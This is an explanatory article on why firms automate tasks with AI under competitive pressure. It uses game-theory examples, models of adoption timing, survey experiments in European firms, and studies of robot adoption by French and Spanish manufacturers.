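# Competitive pressure to automate tasks with AI

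## What competitive pressure to automate means

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did before. Companies, governments and armed forces automate for many reasons, and competitive pressure is the part of their motivation that exists only because they have rivals. For example, a bank, a software supplier or an air force may hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) because a competitor has done so or may soon. Economists study this pressure in markets, and scholars of international relations study a similar pressure in arms races.

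India's IT services companies, which write and maintain software for clients around the world, already feel this pressure. The industry earns about $315 billion a year and has traditionally billed for hours worked. In August 2026, *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026) reported that clients want steep price cuts because AI speeds up the work. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, said clients were asking for the same work faster and for 25% to 30% less. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals were guaranteeing their prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70% to 80% within five to seven years. Tech Mahindra chose not to take that risk, and Infosys walked away from contracts that were no longer profitable. *AI productivity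 pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes clients seeking to renegotiate before the renewal date.

Holding back on automation may be expensive. From April to June 2026, revenue grew 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, another mid-sized supplier, but only 1% to 3% at four much larger suppliers (Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech). The gap doesn't prove that automation wins contracts, since small companies grow faster from a small base, and one analyst also credits their flexible pricing and their speed in putting senior people on a job. But a chief executive who is cautious about automating still has to explain a gap like that to shareholders.

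### Three reasons to automate

A company may automate a task because AI does it more cheaply or better, regardless of what other companies do. Even a company with no competitors would like software that resets forgotten passwords for less than a clerk costs. Whether AI saves money depends on the task and on what the available people earn. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer query it resolves, which is more than many offshore human agents cost, though forecasts that far out deserve little weight in this field.

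Rivals can also change what automation is worth. Without competition, a supplier that bills by the hour has little reason to work faster, because finishing a job in half the time halves its bill. Once a competitor offers the finished result at a lower fixed price, the supplier has to automate or risk losing the client, even if the software hasn't improved. Competitive pressure in the strict sense is this increase in what a supplier stands to lose by not automating.

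A company can face competitive pressure to automate before any rival has done so. When the call-centre company Concentrix lowered its 2026 revenue forecast, its shares fell more than 21% before the market opened, and those of its larger rival Teleperformance fell about 13% with no news of its own, according to The Next Web's *Call-centre stocks slide as investors worry AI makes them uninvestable*. Investors valued both companies lower partly because of what automated agents might do to the call-centre business.

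Imitation can also lead firms to automate, but it is distinct from competitive pressure. Managers often don't know whether AI will work in their business, so they look to other firms for clues. If a rival has replaced its support desk with AI, perhaps its managers have learned that AI can do the work. The rival's decision changes a manager's estimate of the payoff, but not the payoff itself. If a thorough trial then showed that AI did the work badly and saved nothing, imitation would end, but competitive pressure would continue if customers were already leaving for the cheaper firm.

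The motives are hard to separate from outside. Joshi complained that competitors were "at times" doing "irrational things". A low bid could come from managers copying one another's optimism, or from a firm that has calculated it would rather lose money on a contract than lose the client. Two rivals that automate in the same month may be reacting mainly to the same new AI model rather than to each other. The order in which firms automate is therefore weak evidence of competitive pressure unless other evidence rules out these explanations.

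### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A support agent, for example, reads messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and calms angry callers. If software issues the refunds on its own, the firm has automated that task. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person better at a task the person still does, as when software drafts a reply and the agent corrects and sends it.

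The distinction between augmentation and automation is less clear for a whole team than for a single worker. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Devin, a programming agent from the company Cognition, which lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. Devin augments that engineer's work, but the other four may lose their jobs unless the employer finds five times as much work to do.

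Displacement is the loss of paid work by people whose tasks a machine has taken over. In September 2025, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the software company had cut 4,000 customer service roles and that the remaining 5,000 support workers would share the work with AI agents. Yet Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, found that overseas call-centre employment was still rising months later. Employment can grow across an industry while one company displaces workers, so a list of layoffs is a poor guide to total employment. Such a list can also miss people who are never hired. Tata Consultancy Services cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, but the larger change in Indian IT may be that companies stop hiring large numbers of graduates. Graduates who can't find work haven't lost a job, so they don't count as displaced under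 this definition, though the effect on their income can be much the same.

### When rivalry leaves the rivals worse off

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the decision-maker does not count. When an IT company lays off a thousand engineers in one district, nearby cafés lose lunch customers, but the company does not include that loss in its calculations. Externalities can also be positive, as when a firm trains its staff to use AI and their next employer benefits.

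Suppose two firms run support desks, and each makes a profit of $10 million a year. Either could replace its night shift with an AI system that answers customers immediately but costs $2 million a year more than the staff. If only one firm does so, it takes customers who bring the other $5 million in profit. The table gives Firm A's profit, then Firm B's, in millions of dollars.

| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B automates |
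|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its staff** | 10 and 10 | 5 and 13 |
| **Firm A automates** | 13 and 5 | 8 and 8 |

Firm A does better by automating if Firm B keeps its staff (13 against 10), and also if Firm B automates (8 against 5). Automating is therefore Firm A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever Firm B does. Firm B faces the same numbers, so both automate and end up with 8 each, although they would have had 10 each if neither had automated. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each actor's dominant strategy leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would. A firm with no competitor would keep its night shift because automating would lose it $2 million, so competitive pressure is the only reason to automate in this example.

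The two firms could foresee all of this and still automate. Firm A would automate even if it knew what Firm B was going to do, and talking frankly would not help unless something bound them to their agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also arrive at a Prisoner's Dilemma, but through the demand externality, which is the sales that other firms lose when one firm's displaced workers spend less.

People use the phrase more loosely than this. In an interview for *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, called the position of employers "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma" because no company wants to freeze its use of AI alone, which she likened to surrender. But a Prisoner's Dilemma also requires that the companies would all be better off if they all held back. Their unwillingness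 to stop alone doesn't establish this, since runners in a fair race won't stop alone either, and they aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Whether the outcome is bad also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. In the table, the two firms lose $4 million between them, but their customers now get an answer at three in the morning. If that is worth more to the customers than the firms and the night staff lose, the outcome is bad for the firms and good overall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the term cooperative optimum for the level of automation that maximizes the firms' combined profit, which is zero in the example. A benchmark that also counts customers and workers could be higher or lower, so a claim that firms automate "too much" means little unless the benchmark is specified.

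### Building AI and putting it to work

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down, because companies were building systems faster than they could test or understand them. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind voiced support within hours. That debate concerns a race among a small number of developers to build more capable AI. In response, Tavis asked what slowing down would mean for the far more numerous companies that buy these tools and compete to put them to work.

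A slowdown in the race to build AI need not slow the race to automate work with it, or vice versa. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, India's IT suppliers could keep automating with the models already on sale, and their clients would keep asking for discounts. If a country barred AI from its courts, developers would keep building models. The two races also reinforce each other, because buyers' payments help finance the next model, and the next model changes what every buyer's rivals can do. Developers are in both races when they compete to automate their own research.

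Races also differ in whether they end. When two companies race for a patent, the one that files a day late may get nothing, however good its work. The pressure is strongest when the rivals are close together near the finish, and a competitor that falls far behind may sensibly give up. IT contracts, by contrast, come up for renewal every few years. A supplier that loses one can bid for the next, and any advantage lasts only until the others copy it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call a version of this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but all of them do it and the gains cancel out.

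The pace of an ongoing rivalry can still vary. webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026) reports that the bank Nomura expects the fall in Indian IT prices to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already been through one round of cuts. Rivals who expect to compete again can punish anyone who breaks an informal agreement to hold back, but a contest for a single prize has no later round in which to do so. States and AI developers sometimes disagree about which kind of race they are in, and a government that believes there is a single prize will accept risks that would look foolish in an ongoing rivalry.

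### Why general-purpose AI spreads the pressure

Earlier machines mostly did one thing. A power loom wove cloth and a cash machine handed out banknotes, so each put pressure on only one trade. Computers were more flexible, but somebody had to write a program for each use.

General-purpose AI can do tasks in many fields without being built for each one. Goldman Sachs, a bank, and Infosys, an IT supplier, both use Devin, an AI coding agent. The US Census Bureau's questions to businesses about AI give examples of uses that include marketing, coding, customer service, pricing and quality control. An improvement in one model can therefore change the options of law firms, insurers and software companies in the same week, and firms in each field then have to consider how their competitors will use it.

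Firms still need time and money to fit a general model into a particular business. Tata Consultancy Services is hiring more engineers to work directly with clients on this, and Nomura thinks the need will keep IT suppliers in business. So the pressure can appear in many fields at about the same time but affect them at different speeds. A displaced weaver could look for work in a trade that had no looms. Changing trades is less dependable when many fields face the pressure at once, because a displaced programmer may find that neighbouring trades are automating too.

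### What AI can do and how many firms use it

The prices clients now pay give a rough measure of what AI can do in commercial work. Nomura puts clients' AI-related savings on IT services at 25% to 40%, compared with the renewal discounts of 15% to 25% that were usual before AI. Some of those savings reflect bargaining power as well as the software. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2024 estimate that roughly 80% of US workers hold jobs containing tasks that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could automate. That figure counts every job with such tasks, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs would disappear.

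Adoption figures vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 24.6% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks in early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Most businesses are small, and large ones use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) calculates from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Payment records from the company Ramp show a much higher figure, with 55.9% of its business customers paying for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that those customers are not a sample of all firms, and that a payment does not show that anybody uses the product.

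Firms can use AI without automating tasks, let alone displacing workers. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years. The executives expected AI to cut their workforces by 0.7% on average over the next three. Both surveys predate most of the growth in use during 2026, so they are better evidence about early adoption than about the present.

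These numbers don't show why a firm adopted AI, which leaves two questions open. The first is whether rivalry makes firms automate faster than cheaper and better machines would have led them to anyway. The second is whether the result is worse than some alternative that the rivals, or a government, could actually achieve. The answer to one can be yes and the other no. For example, competition may make Indian suppliers automate sooner and leave the world with cheaper software and few regrets. Some outcomes that look better on paper are also not real alternatives. If the suppliers agreed to keep billing by the hour, they might all be richer, but any one of them could break the agreement at the next tender, clients could take the work in-house, and competition law in many countries would forbid it.

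## How a rival's automation changes a firm's own choice

A rival's automation affects a firm most directly by lowering prices, as in Indian IT services. Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, finds that in general, as more firms adopt a technology that lowers costs, prices fall, and so do the profits of firms that haven't adopted it.

Even if a rival's automation lowers a firm's profits, the firm has a reason to automate only if it would earn more by automating than automation costs. The rival's move can make that more or less likely. Gans's example is AI that forecasts demand. A firm with a good forecast produces more when prices will be high and less when they will be low, which reduces swings in price. Firms without a forecast may then be no worse off, and the next firm to buy one gains less from it. AI agents that do the work of a support desk cut costs more directly,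 so the general rule probably fits them better.

A rival can also win customers by being faster, especially where the first to respond takes the business. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that choose between AI and human-run strategies. Once AI is widespread, it earns its users nothing extra, but a firm that went back to slower human methods would lose money. Managers in the model also hurt their reputations if they depart from what their peers do. Because this harms the manager and not the firm, a manager may feel compelled to use AI even when shareholders would gain from holding back.

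Investors can apply pressure before customers do, as the fall in Teleperformance's shares showed. A firm with a low share price raises less money when it sells new shares, and lenders who expect it to lose ground may charge it higher interest. In *The Neoliberal Paradox*, the economist James Crotty described companies facing financial markets that demand ever higher profits and product markets that make such profits impossible. Automation may not relieve that pressure quickly. Outside the technology industry, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower at firms in the early stages of adoption than at firms with little or no AI. Margins at the most advanced firms were 12.6 points higher, although this may be because the firms with the most to gain adopted AI fastest.

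### An example with two firms

In a Cournot model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers will take the total. Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price in dollars is 10 minus their combined output in millions of units. Each unit costs $4 to make. Automation cuts that to $2, but a firm that automates must also pay a fixed cost, F, every year.

Each firm picks its most profitable output given what the other produces. A firm with unit cost c whose rival has unit cost d ends up producing (10 − 2c + d)/3, and its profit before paying F is the square of that number. The last column of the table shows consumer surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they did pay. Profits and surplus are in millions of dollars a year.

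| Who automates | Price | Profit before paying F | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $6.00 | 4 each | 8.00 |
| One firm | $5.33 | 11.11 for that firm, 1.78 for the other | 10.89 |
| Both firms | $4.67 | 7.11 each | 14.22 |

Suppose automating costs a firm F = 5. Before that cost, automating raises the firm's profit by 7.11 if its rival keeps the old method (from 4 to 11.11) and by 5.33 if its rival automates (from 1.78 to 7.11). Both gains exceed 5, so automating is the dominant strategy. Both firms therefore automate, and each earns 2.11 after the cost, less than the 4 each would earn if neither automated.

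The firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both automate, they lose 3.78 together, while their customers gain 6.22 because the price drops from $6 to $4.67. The combined gain of firms and customers would be 0.33 higher if only one firm automated, because the second firm spends 5 mostly to win back sales from the first. Milliou and Petrakis (2009), in *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition*, reach a similar result for the second of two firms when their products are close substitutes and the new technology isn't too drastic an improvement. When the products differ enough, they find that firms adopt too slowly.

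When automation costs $6 million (F = 6), only one firm automates. It earns $5.11 million, and the other firm earns $1.78 million. If the second firm also automated, its profit would fall to $1.11 million, because automating would add only $5.33 million before the $6 million cost. A saving of $2 a unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units, and the first firm's lower costs have already cut the second firm's sales from 2 million units to 1.33 million. A rival's automation can therefore hurt a firm badly and also weaken its incentive to automate.

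A firm with no rival would automate at either cost. It would earn 9 with the old method and 16 with the new one, a gain of 7. Rivalry here mostly determines who ends up with the savings. It doesn't cause the automation, whereas it did in the example of the two support desks, where a single firm would have kept its night shift.

The example leaves workers out. If unit costs were all wages, the two firms' payroll would fall from 16 to 10.67 when both automated. That loss of 5.33 is more than twice firms and customers' combined gain of 2.44, so the displaced workers would have to earn back a little over half of their lost wages elsewhere for automation to produce a net gain. The example also ignores the sales that firms lose when those workers spend less, which are central to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

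### When the firm's survival is at stake

Suppose now that F is 5 and each firm must make at least 2 a year to pay its lenders, or close. If both automate, each makes 2.11 and survives. A firm that doesn't automate when its rival does makes 1.78 and closes, whereas before it would only have made 0.33 a year less than if it had automated.

The automated rival also has more to gain. If it had the market to itself, it would charge $6, the same price customers paid before any firm automated, and make a profit of 11 a year.

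Crotty called this kind of spending coerced investment in *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory* (1993). Crotty and Goldstein modeled the idea in *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts* (1992). In calm times, managers weigh growth against financial safety, since borrowing to expand raises the risk that the firm can't pay its lenders. Under these conditions, tougher competition reduces investment because thinner margins make debt riskier.

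When managers think their market share is about to fall below what they need to withstand later competition from stronger rivals, they borrow heavily for labour-saving equipment even while profits are falling. They also take on layoffs and fights with unions that they had previously judged too risky. They expect this to make the next few years worse, but hope the firm will survive them. Crotty and Goldstein were writing about American manufacturers facing foreign competition in the 1980s.

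Crotty (2000), in *Slow Growth, Destructive Competition, and Low Road Labor Relations*, explains that many firms in this position stay in the industry and fight because specialized equipment loses much of its value when sold. He cites a study of aerospace in which equipment leaving the industry sold for only a third of its replacement cost. The argument applies only partly to AI. A company can cancel a software subscription far more easily than it can sell a steel mill, but it cannot easily rehire an experienced support team after dismissing it.

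### Going first or waiting

AI keeps getting better, so a firm also has to choose when to automate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment now with running a pilot or waiting. Deploying now makes sense if enough of what the firm builds will still be useful with later AI systems. Competition makes delay more expensive, so less of that work has to stay useful to justify deploying now. The paper represents competition only as an added cost of waiting and doesn't model what rivals do.

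*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) also models the rival's choice. Two identical firms each commit in advance to a date for installing a cost-cutting technology whose price falls over time. Suppose the firms earn the yearly profits from the Cournot example but pay for the technology once instead of paying an annual fee. The price is $80 million today and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Delay then saves a firm about a quarter of the current price per year.

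The first firm waits until that saving has dropped to the $7.11 million a year it would gain by automating, which takes 5.2 years. The second firm would gain only $5.33 million a year, so it waits 6.6 years. The two automate at different times even though they are identical and know exactly what the technology is worth. In a companion paper, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1981), Reinganum found the same staggering with any number of firms. A firm can therefore adopt late without being badly managed or short of information. Delays can be long. Hoppe (2002) notes in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace, a steelmaking process, in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964.

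Firms usually can't commit to an adoption date years ahead. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyzes what happens when they don't. In the example, going first after 5.2 years is better than going second, so each firm would like to move slightly before the other. This pushes the first adoption earlier until going first is no better than going second, which happens at 1.6 years, when the technology still costs about $58 million. Each firm is then worth about $100 million, counting all future profits at 5% interest. If the firms could have committed to dates, the leader would have been worth $110 million and the follower $107 million.

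Fudenberg and Tirole also show that firms can avoid this race to pre-empt and both adopt late if the gain from moving first is small enough. In the example, both firms could wait 9.3 years to automate. Each would then be worth $111 million, and neither would gain by moving early as long as it trusted the other to wait. Reassurance about the other's plans would therefore help these firms, but not firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With late adoption, customers would wait longest for lower prices. Hendricks found in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can also preserve some of the gains from delay.

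Hoppe describes a model in which firms are uncertain about a new technology, and the first to adopt it reveals to everyone whether it works. If success is unlikely enough, each firm prefers the other to go first, but a small change in the odds can make them race to adopt it instead. This would help explain why an industry might hesitate over AI for years and then adopt it within months, though a better AI model or imitation could also cause such a rush.

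### Whether more competition means more automation

A firm that already earns a good profit with its old method has less to gain from a new one, because part of the new profit only replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect, which goes back to Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). In the Cournot example, a firm alone in the market would pay up to $7 million for automation. If many small firms instead sold a total of 6 million units at their cost of $4, an inventor who owned the new method could charge them $2 a unit to use it and collect $12 million.

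Arrow concluded that competition gives a stronger incentive to cut costs than monopoly does. But the gain of 12 goes to whoever controls the invention. If every firm can buy the same AI model, most of the gain will go to the developer or to customers, and automating may not make the firms any richer. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that monopoly can give the stronger incentive when a company uses a technology to launch a better product instead of making the old one more cheaply.

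In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues argue that competition encourages some firms to innovate and discourages others. Suppose a firm that leads in technology earns 10 and a firm that lags behind earns nothing. Two firms that are level earn 4 each if competition is mild and 1 each if it is fierce. Fiercer competition then raises the reward for pulling ahead from 6 to 9, but cuts the reward for catching up from 4 to 1.

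When competition is mild, evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead, so many industries stay evenly matched, and more competition would spur their firms to innovate. When it is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead, which leaves many industries with a laggard that sees little point in catching up. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern among 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They took thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited.

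Patents measure invention, but most firms that automate with AI buy existing technology. A laggard that can rent the same model as the leader may catch up much more cheaply than one that has to do its own research, so the downward half of the curve may be weaker for AI adoption. Easier catching-up also shortens the leader's advantage. Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that faster copying by rivals can either increase or reduce a dominant firm's innovation.

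### When "we have no choice" is true

The Cournot example can help check an executive's claim that competition leaves no choice but to automate. The claim is true when F is 5 and the firm needs a profit of 2 to survive, because it survives if it automates and closes if it doesn't. Without that threshold, holding out costs the firm $0.33 million a year, which shareholders may dislike but could bear. With F at 6, the firm is better off not following its rival, and if it also needed 2 to survive, it would fail whether or not it automated.

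A firm's claim that competition forced it to automate is also misleading if it would have automated without competitors. And pressure to use AI doesn't always lead firms to replace people. Bughin (2023), in *Does artificial intelligence kill employment growth*, points out that firms can respond to rivals by using AI to create new products. His survey of 3,000 large companies dates from 2017, when AI could do far less, but firms still have that option.

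Some companies will blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. When the newsletter Unpopular Front applied Crotty's theory to AI, one reader compared this to retail chains blaming shoplifting for store closures after they had expanded too far. A firm can credibly say that AI competition forced its cuts if it keeps losing contracts to cheaper automated rivals and is close to breaching its loan terms. A firm with healthy margins and a full order book can only point to a future threat, which is harder for outsiders to check and easier to exaggerate.

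A firm may truly have no choice but to automate, but only while its rival remains free to do so. If a rule stopped both firms in the example from automating, each would keep its profit of 4, and their customers would keep paying $6 instead of $4.67.

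## What the evidence shows about competition and automation in firms

Rival firms may automate at the same time because a new AI model has become available, so timing alone can't show whether they are responding to each other. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers have to change what a firm expects its rivals to do and hold everything else constant. A few have done this in experiments. Others have followed manufacturers for years after their competitors bought robots, and these studies give the best evidence on how much firms lose by not automating.

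### Whether firms invest because their rivals do

For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries in the last quarter of 2025. They asked each firm what share of firms of the same size and sector had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. A randomly chosen half of the firms then saw the true figures. Finally, every firm said how many of these competitors it expected to invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what share of its own investment would go to AI.

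Most firms had guessed too low. The average guess for the home country was about 16%, roughly 14 percentage points below the true figure. Firms that saw the true figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for firms that didn't. Because the firms that saw the figures were chosen at random, the information almost certainly caused the difference.

The firms had misjudged domestic and foreign competitors by different amounts, so correcting them changed the two beliefs unequally. This let Baumann and colleagues estimate the effect of each belief separately. If a firm came to expect one more in every hundred domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

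This looks like competitive pressure, but it could also be imitation, if firms took their peers' investment as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues point out that a monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but would feel no competition. So if competition is part of the explanation, the effect should be larger where domestic competition is stronger. The table shows how much firms responded, in percentage points, to each additional point of expected investment by domestic competitors.

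| Comparison | Domestic competition probably stronger | Domestic competition probably weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller firms and larger firms | 0.835* | 0.430 |
| Less concentrated and more concentrated markets | 0.803* | 0.418 |
| Sectors that trade little across borders and sectors that trade a lot | 0.680 | 0.465* |
| Firms that export less and firms that export more | 0.710* | 0.490 |

All four comparisons point towards competition, but one estimate in each, marked with an asterisk, is unreliable because the information shifted that group's beliefs too little. Learning could also produce some of the same differences. A small firm without its own technical staff may have more to learn from its neighbours than a large firm does, and a firm that sells only in its own country may find domestic examples more relevant.

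An earlier experiment in Italy, which shared three researchers with the euro area experiment, points the other way. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms to tell a random half how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robots. Firms had underestimated adoption by an average of 24.6 points. The information made them 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robots, an increase of about 18%. It had no significant effect on their plans to adopt AI, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

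The effects in Italy were also somewhat larger in concentrated markets and among firms with high markups, where competition is presumably weaker. These differences were not statistically significant, but Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must explain part of the response.

The results for AI conflict less than they seem to, because the Italian researchers looked at whether a firm planned to adopt AI, while the euro area researchers looked mainly at how much it planned to spend. When Baumann and colleagues looked at whether firms would invest in AI at all, their estimate of the effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. About 78% of the firms that saw no figures already planned to invest something. Together, the two experiments support the claim that news about rivals makes some firms spend more on AI, but they don't show that it leads many firms to adopt AI that otherwise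 wouldn't have.

A manager who has just read that competitors are investing in AI may also report higher planned investment on a questionnaire without changing the budget. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, therefore followed German firms over time. He gave randomly chosen firms information about documented productivity gains from AI or about how many firms in their industry had adopted it. The information raised their estimates of what AI could do. Among firms where the person answering had a lot of authority over decisions, those given information were more likely to have adopted AI a year later.

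That is good evidence that such information changes what firms do, but the information works through beliefs about the technology, so the evidence supports learning more than rivalry. Menkhoff also found that information about competitors had direct effects. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, as one would expect if they thought more of their rivals now had lower costs. Firms that hadn't yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. This makes sense if they took their competitors' adoption as a sign that AI would soon benefit them too, but it would be an odd reaction to a threat.

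### A study that is really about bad publicity

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, whose model of layoffs appeared earlier, write that research has shown that competitive pressure accelerates AI adoption, citing "Li et al., 2025". This appears to be Li, Huang and Shi (2025), *Forced to Change?*, which examines a different kind of pressure by studying what companies do after the media report labour problems such as discrimination or unpaid wages.

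Li, Huang and Shi studied US public companies from 2010 to 2018, using 18,759 yearly observations. They measured AI investment by counting job advertisements that asked for AI skills. In one version of the analysis, companies posted roughly a quarter more of these advertisements after media reports of labour problems, but did not increase their other IT spending in the same way. Companies that invested in AI went on to use less labour, which suggests that they were automating tasks and not just helping workers do them better.

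The *Supplementary Online Appendices for Forced to Change?* list no measure of product-market competition among their variables. The analysis also compares companies with others in the same industry and year, which removes any pressure that affects a whole industry equally, so it could miss much of the effect of competition even if that effect were large.

The mix-up may be an honest mistake arising from *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025), a University of Miami article about the research. In it, Shi said that if competitors have the technology, "then you have to do the same to cut costs." Shi was explaining why the trend would continue, but the researchers had not tested that explanation.

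Investment data also do not isolate the effect of competitive pressure. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that firms with a higher "AI beta", a measure of their exposure to AI, increased their capital spending faster in the quarters ending between October 2025 and June 2026. It finds no clear link between AI beta and research spending once it accounts for other differences between firms. Exposure to AI can reflect competitive pressure, when a firm's rivals could take its customers, but a firm can also be exposed because it sells AI or could save money with it.

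*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* estimates that adoption by large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology companies far ahead of the rest. Technology companies face fierce competition, but they also have more programmers, and programming is one of the things AI does best, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributes to their lead.

### What managers believe about their rivals

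Firms in both the Italian and the euro area surveys underestimated how far ahead their competitors were in adopting AI. Executives often say they are afraid of falling behind, but if that fear were the main reason for adopting AI, one might expect managers to overestimate their competitors' lead. Many managers who seem relaxed about AI may not know what their competitors have bought.

The euro area firms also mistakenly believed that AI investment was more common among similar firms in Germany, France and Italy than in their own country. The average share was 25% in those three countries and 29% in the other nine. Changing what firms believed about these foreign competitors had little effect on their plans. This is evidence against the idea that a general sense of a global AI race drives ordinary firms. They seem to care much more about competitors in their own market, or to learn more from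 them.

The European Central Bank and the European Commission run the euro area survey, and the Bank of Italy runs the Italian one. None of these institutions sells AI, whereas a software supplier or consultancy that asks executives whether they fear being left behind has an obvious interest in the answer. Even a neutral survey can't establish why firms automate by asking managers, because "our competitors forced us" is easier to tell staff than "we wanted a smaller wage bill". The experiments avoid this problem by comparing what firms do after seeing different information.

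However, public institutions can have their own interest in more adoption. Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms may invest too little in AI because they know too little about their competitors, and that governments could run campaigns to inform them. That is sensible if firms respond because they learn that AI is useful. If they respond because they fear losing customers, a campaign would also add to the competitive pressure, and firms would spend some of the extra money only to win back sales from one another.

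### What happens to firms that don't adopt

The best evidence on how a firm's automation affects its rivals comes from industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms that were active from 2010 to 2015. It identified robot buyers from a government survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. In those years, 598 firms, about 1%, bought robots, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

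The firms that bought robots grew faster than similar firms in the same industry and area. Over the five years, their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) rose by about 20% more, and the hours their employees worked rose by 10.9% more. The share of value added that went to workers fell by 4.3 percentage points, because value added grew much faster than pay. The gain in hours shrinks to 5.4% when larger firms are given more weight.

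To measure the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot buyers. Suppose two firms both mainly make metal parts, but one also sells plastic parts in a market where several large producers have bought robots. That firm faces more competition from robot buyers, though both firms have the same main industry. Comparing such firms helps rule out a decline across the whole industry as the explanation.

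A 10-percentage-point increase in robot adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.4% to 4.6%. The associated fall in value added was 2.1%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Together, these estimates imply that robot adoption reduced employment in the industry even though adopters added jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that average robot adoption in their sample, 20 percentage points, raised industry employment by 0.7% through the growth of adopters and lowered it by 3.9% through the losses of their competitors, for a net fall of 3.2%. This calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper manufactured goods created in other industries.

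The French study is observational. Firms chose whether to buy robots, and ambitious firms with good prospects may have been more likely to buy them. Such firms might have grown and taken business from their competitors even without robots. The researchers acknowledge this possibility for the adopters' growth, and it also makes the competitors' losses harder to attribute to robots alone.

Spanish data cover a much longer period. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used a survey of about 1,900 manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. They found that firms that adopted robots had already been producing more, and more efficiently, than other firms. To allow for this, they gave more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand, and compared how the two groups changed. Adopters' output rose by 20% to 25% within four years, and their employment by about 10%.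 The method corrects only for differences that the survey recorded, so it can't rule out that better management or an unrecorded new order contributed to the gains.

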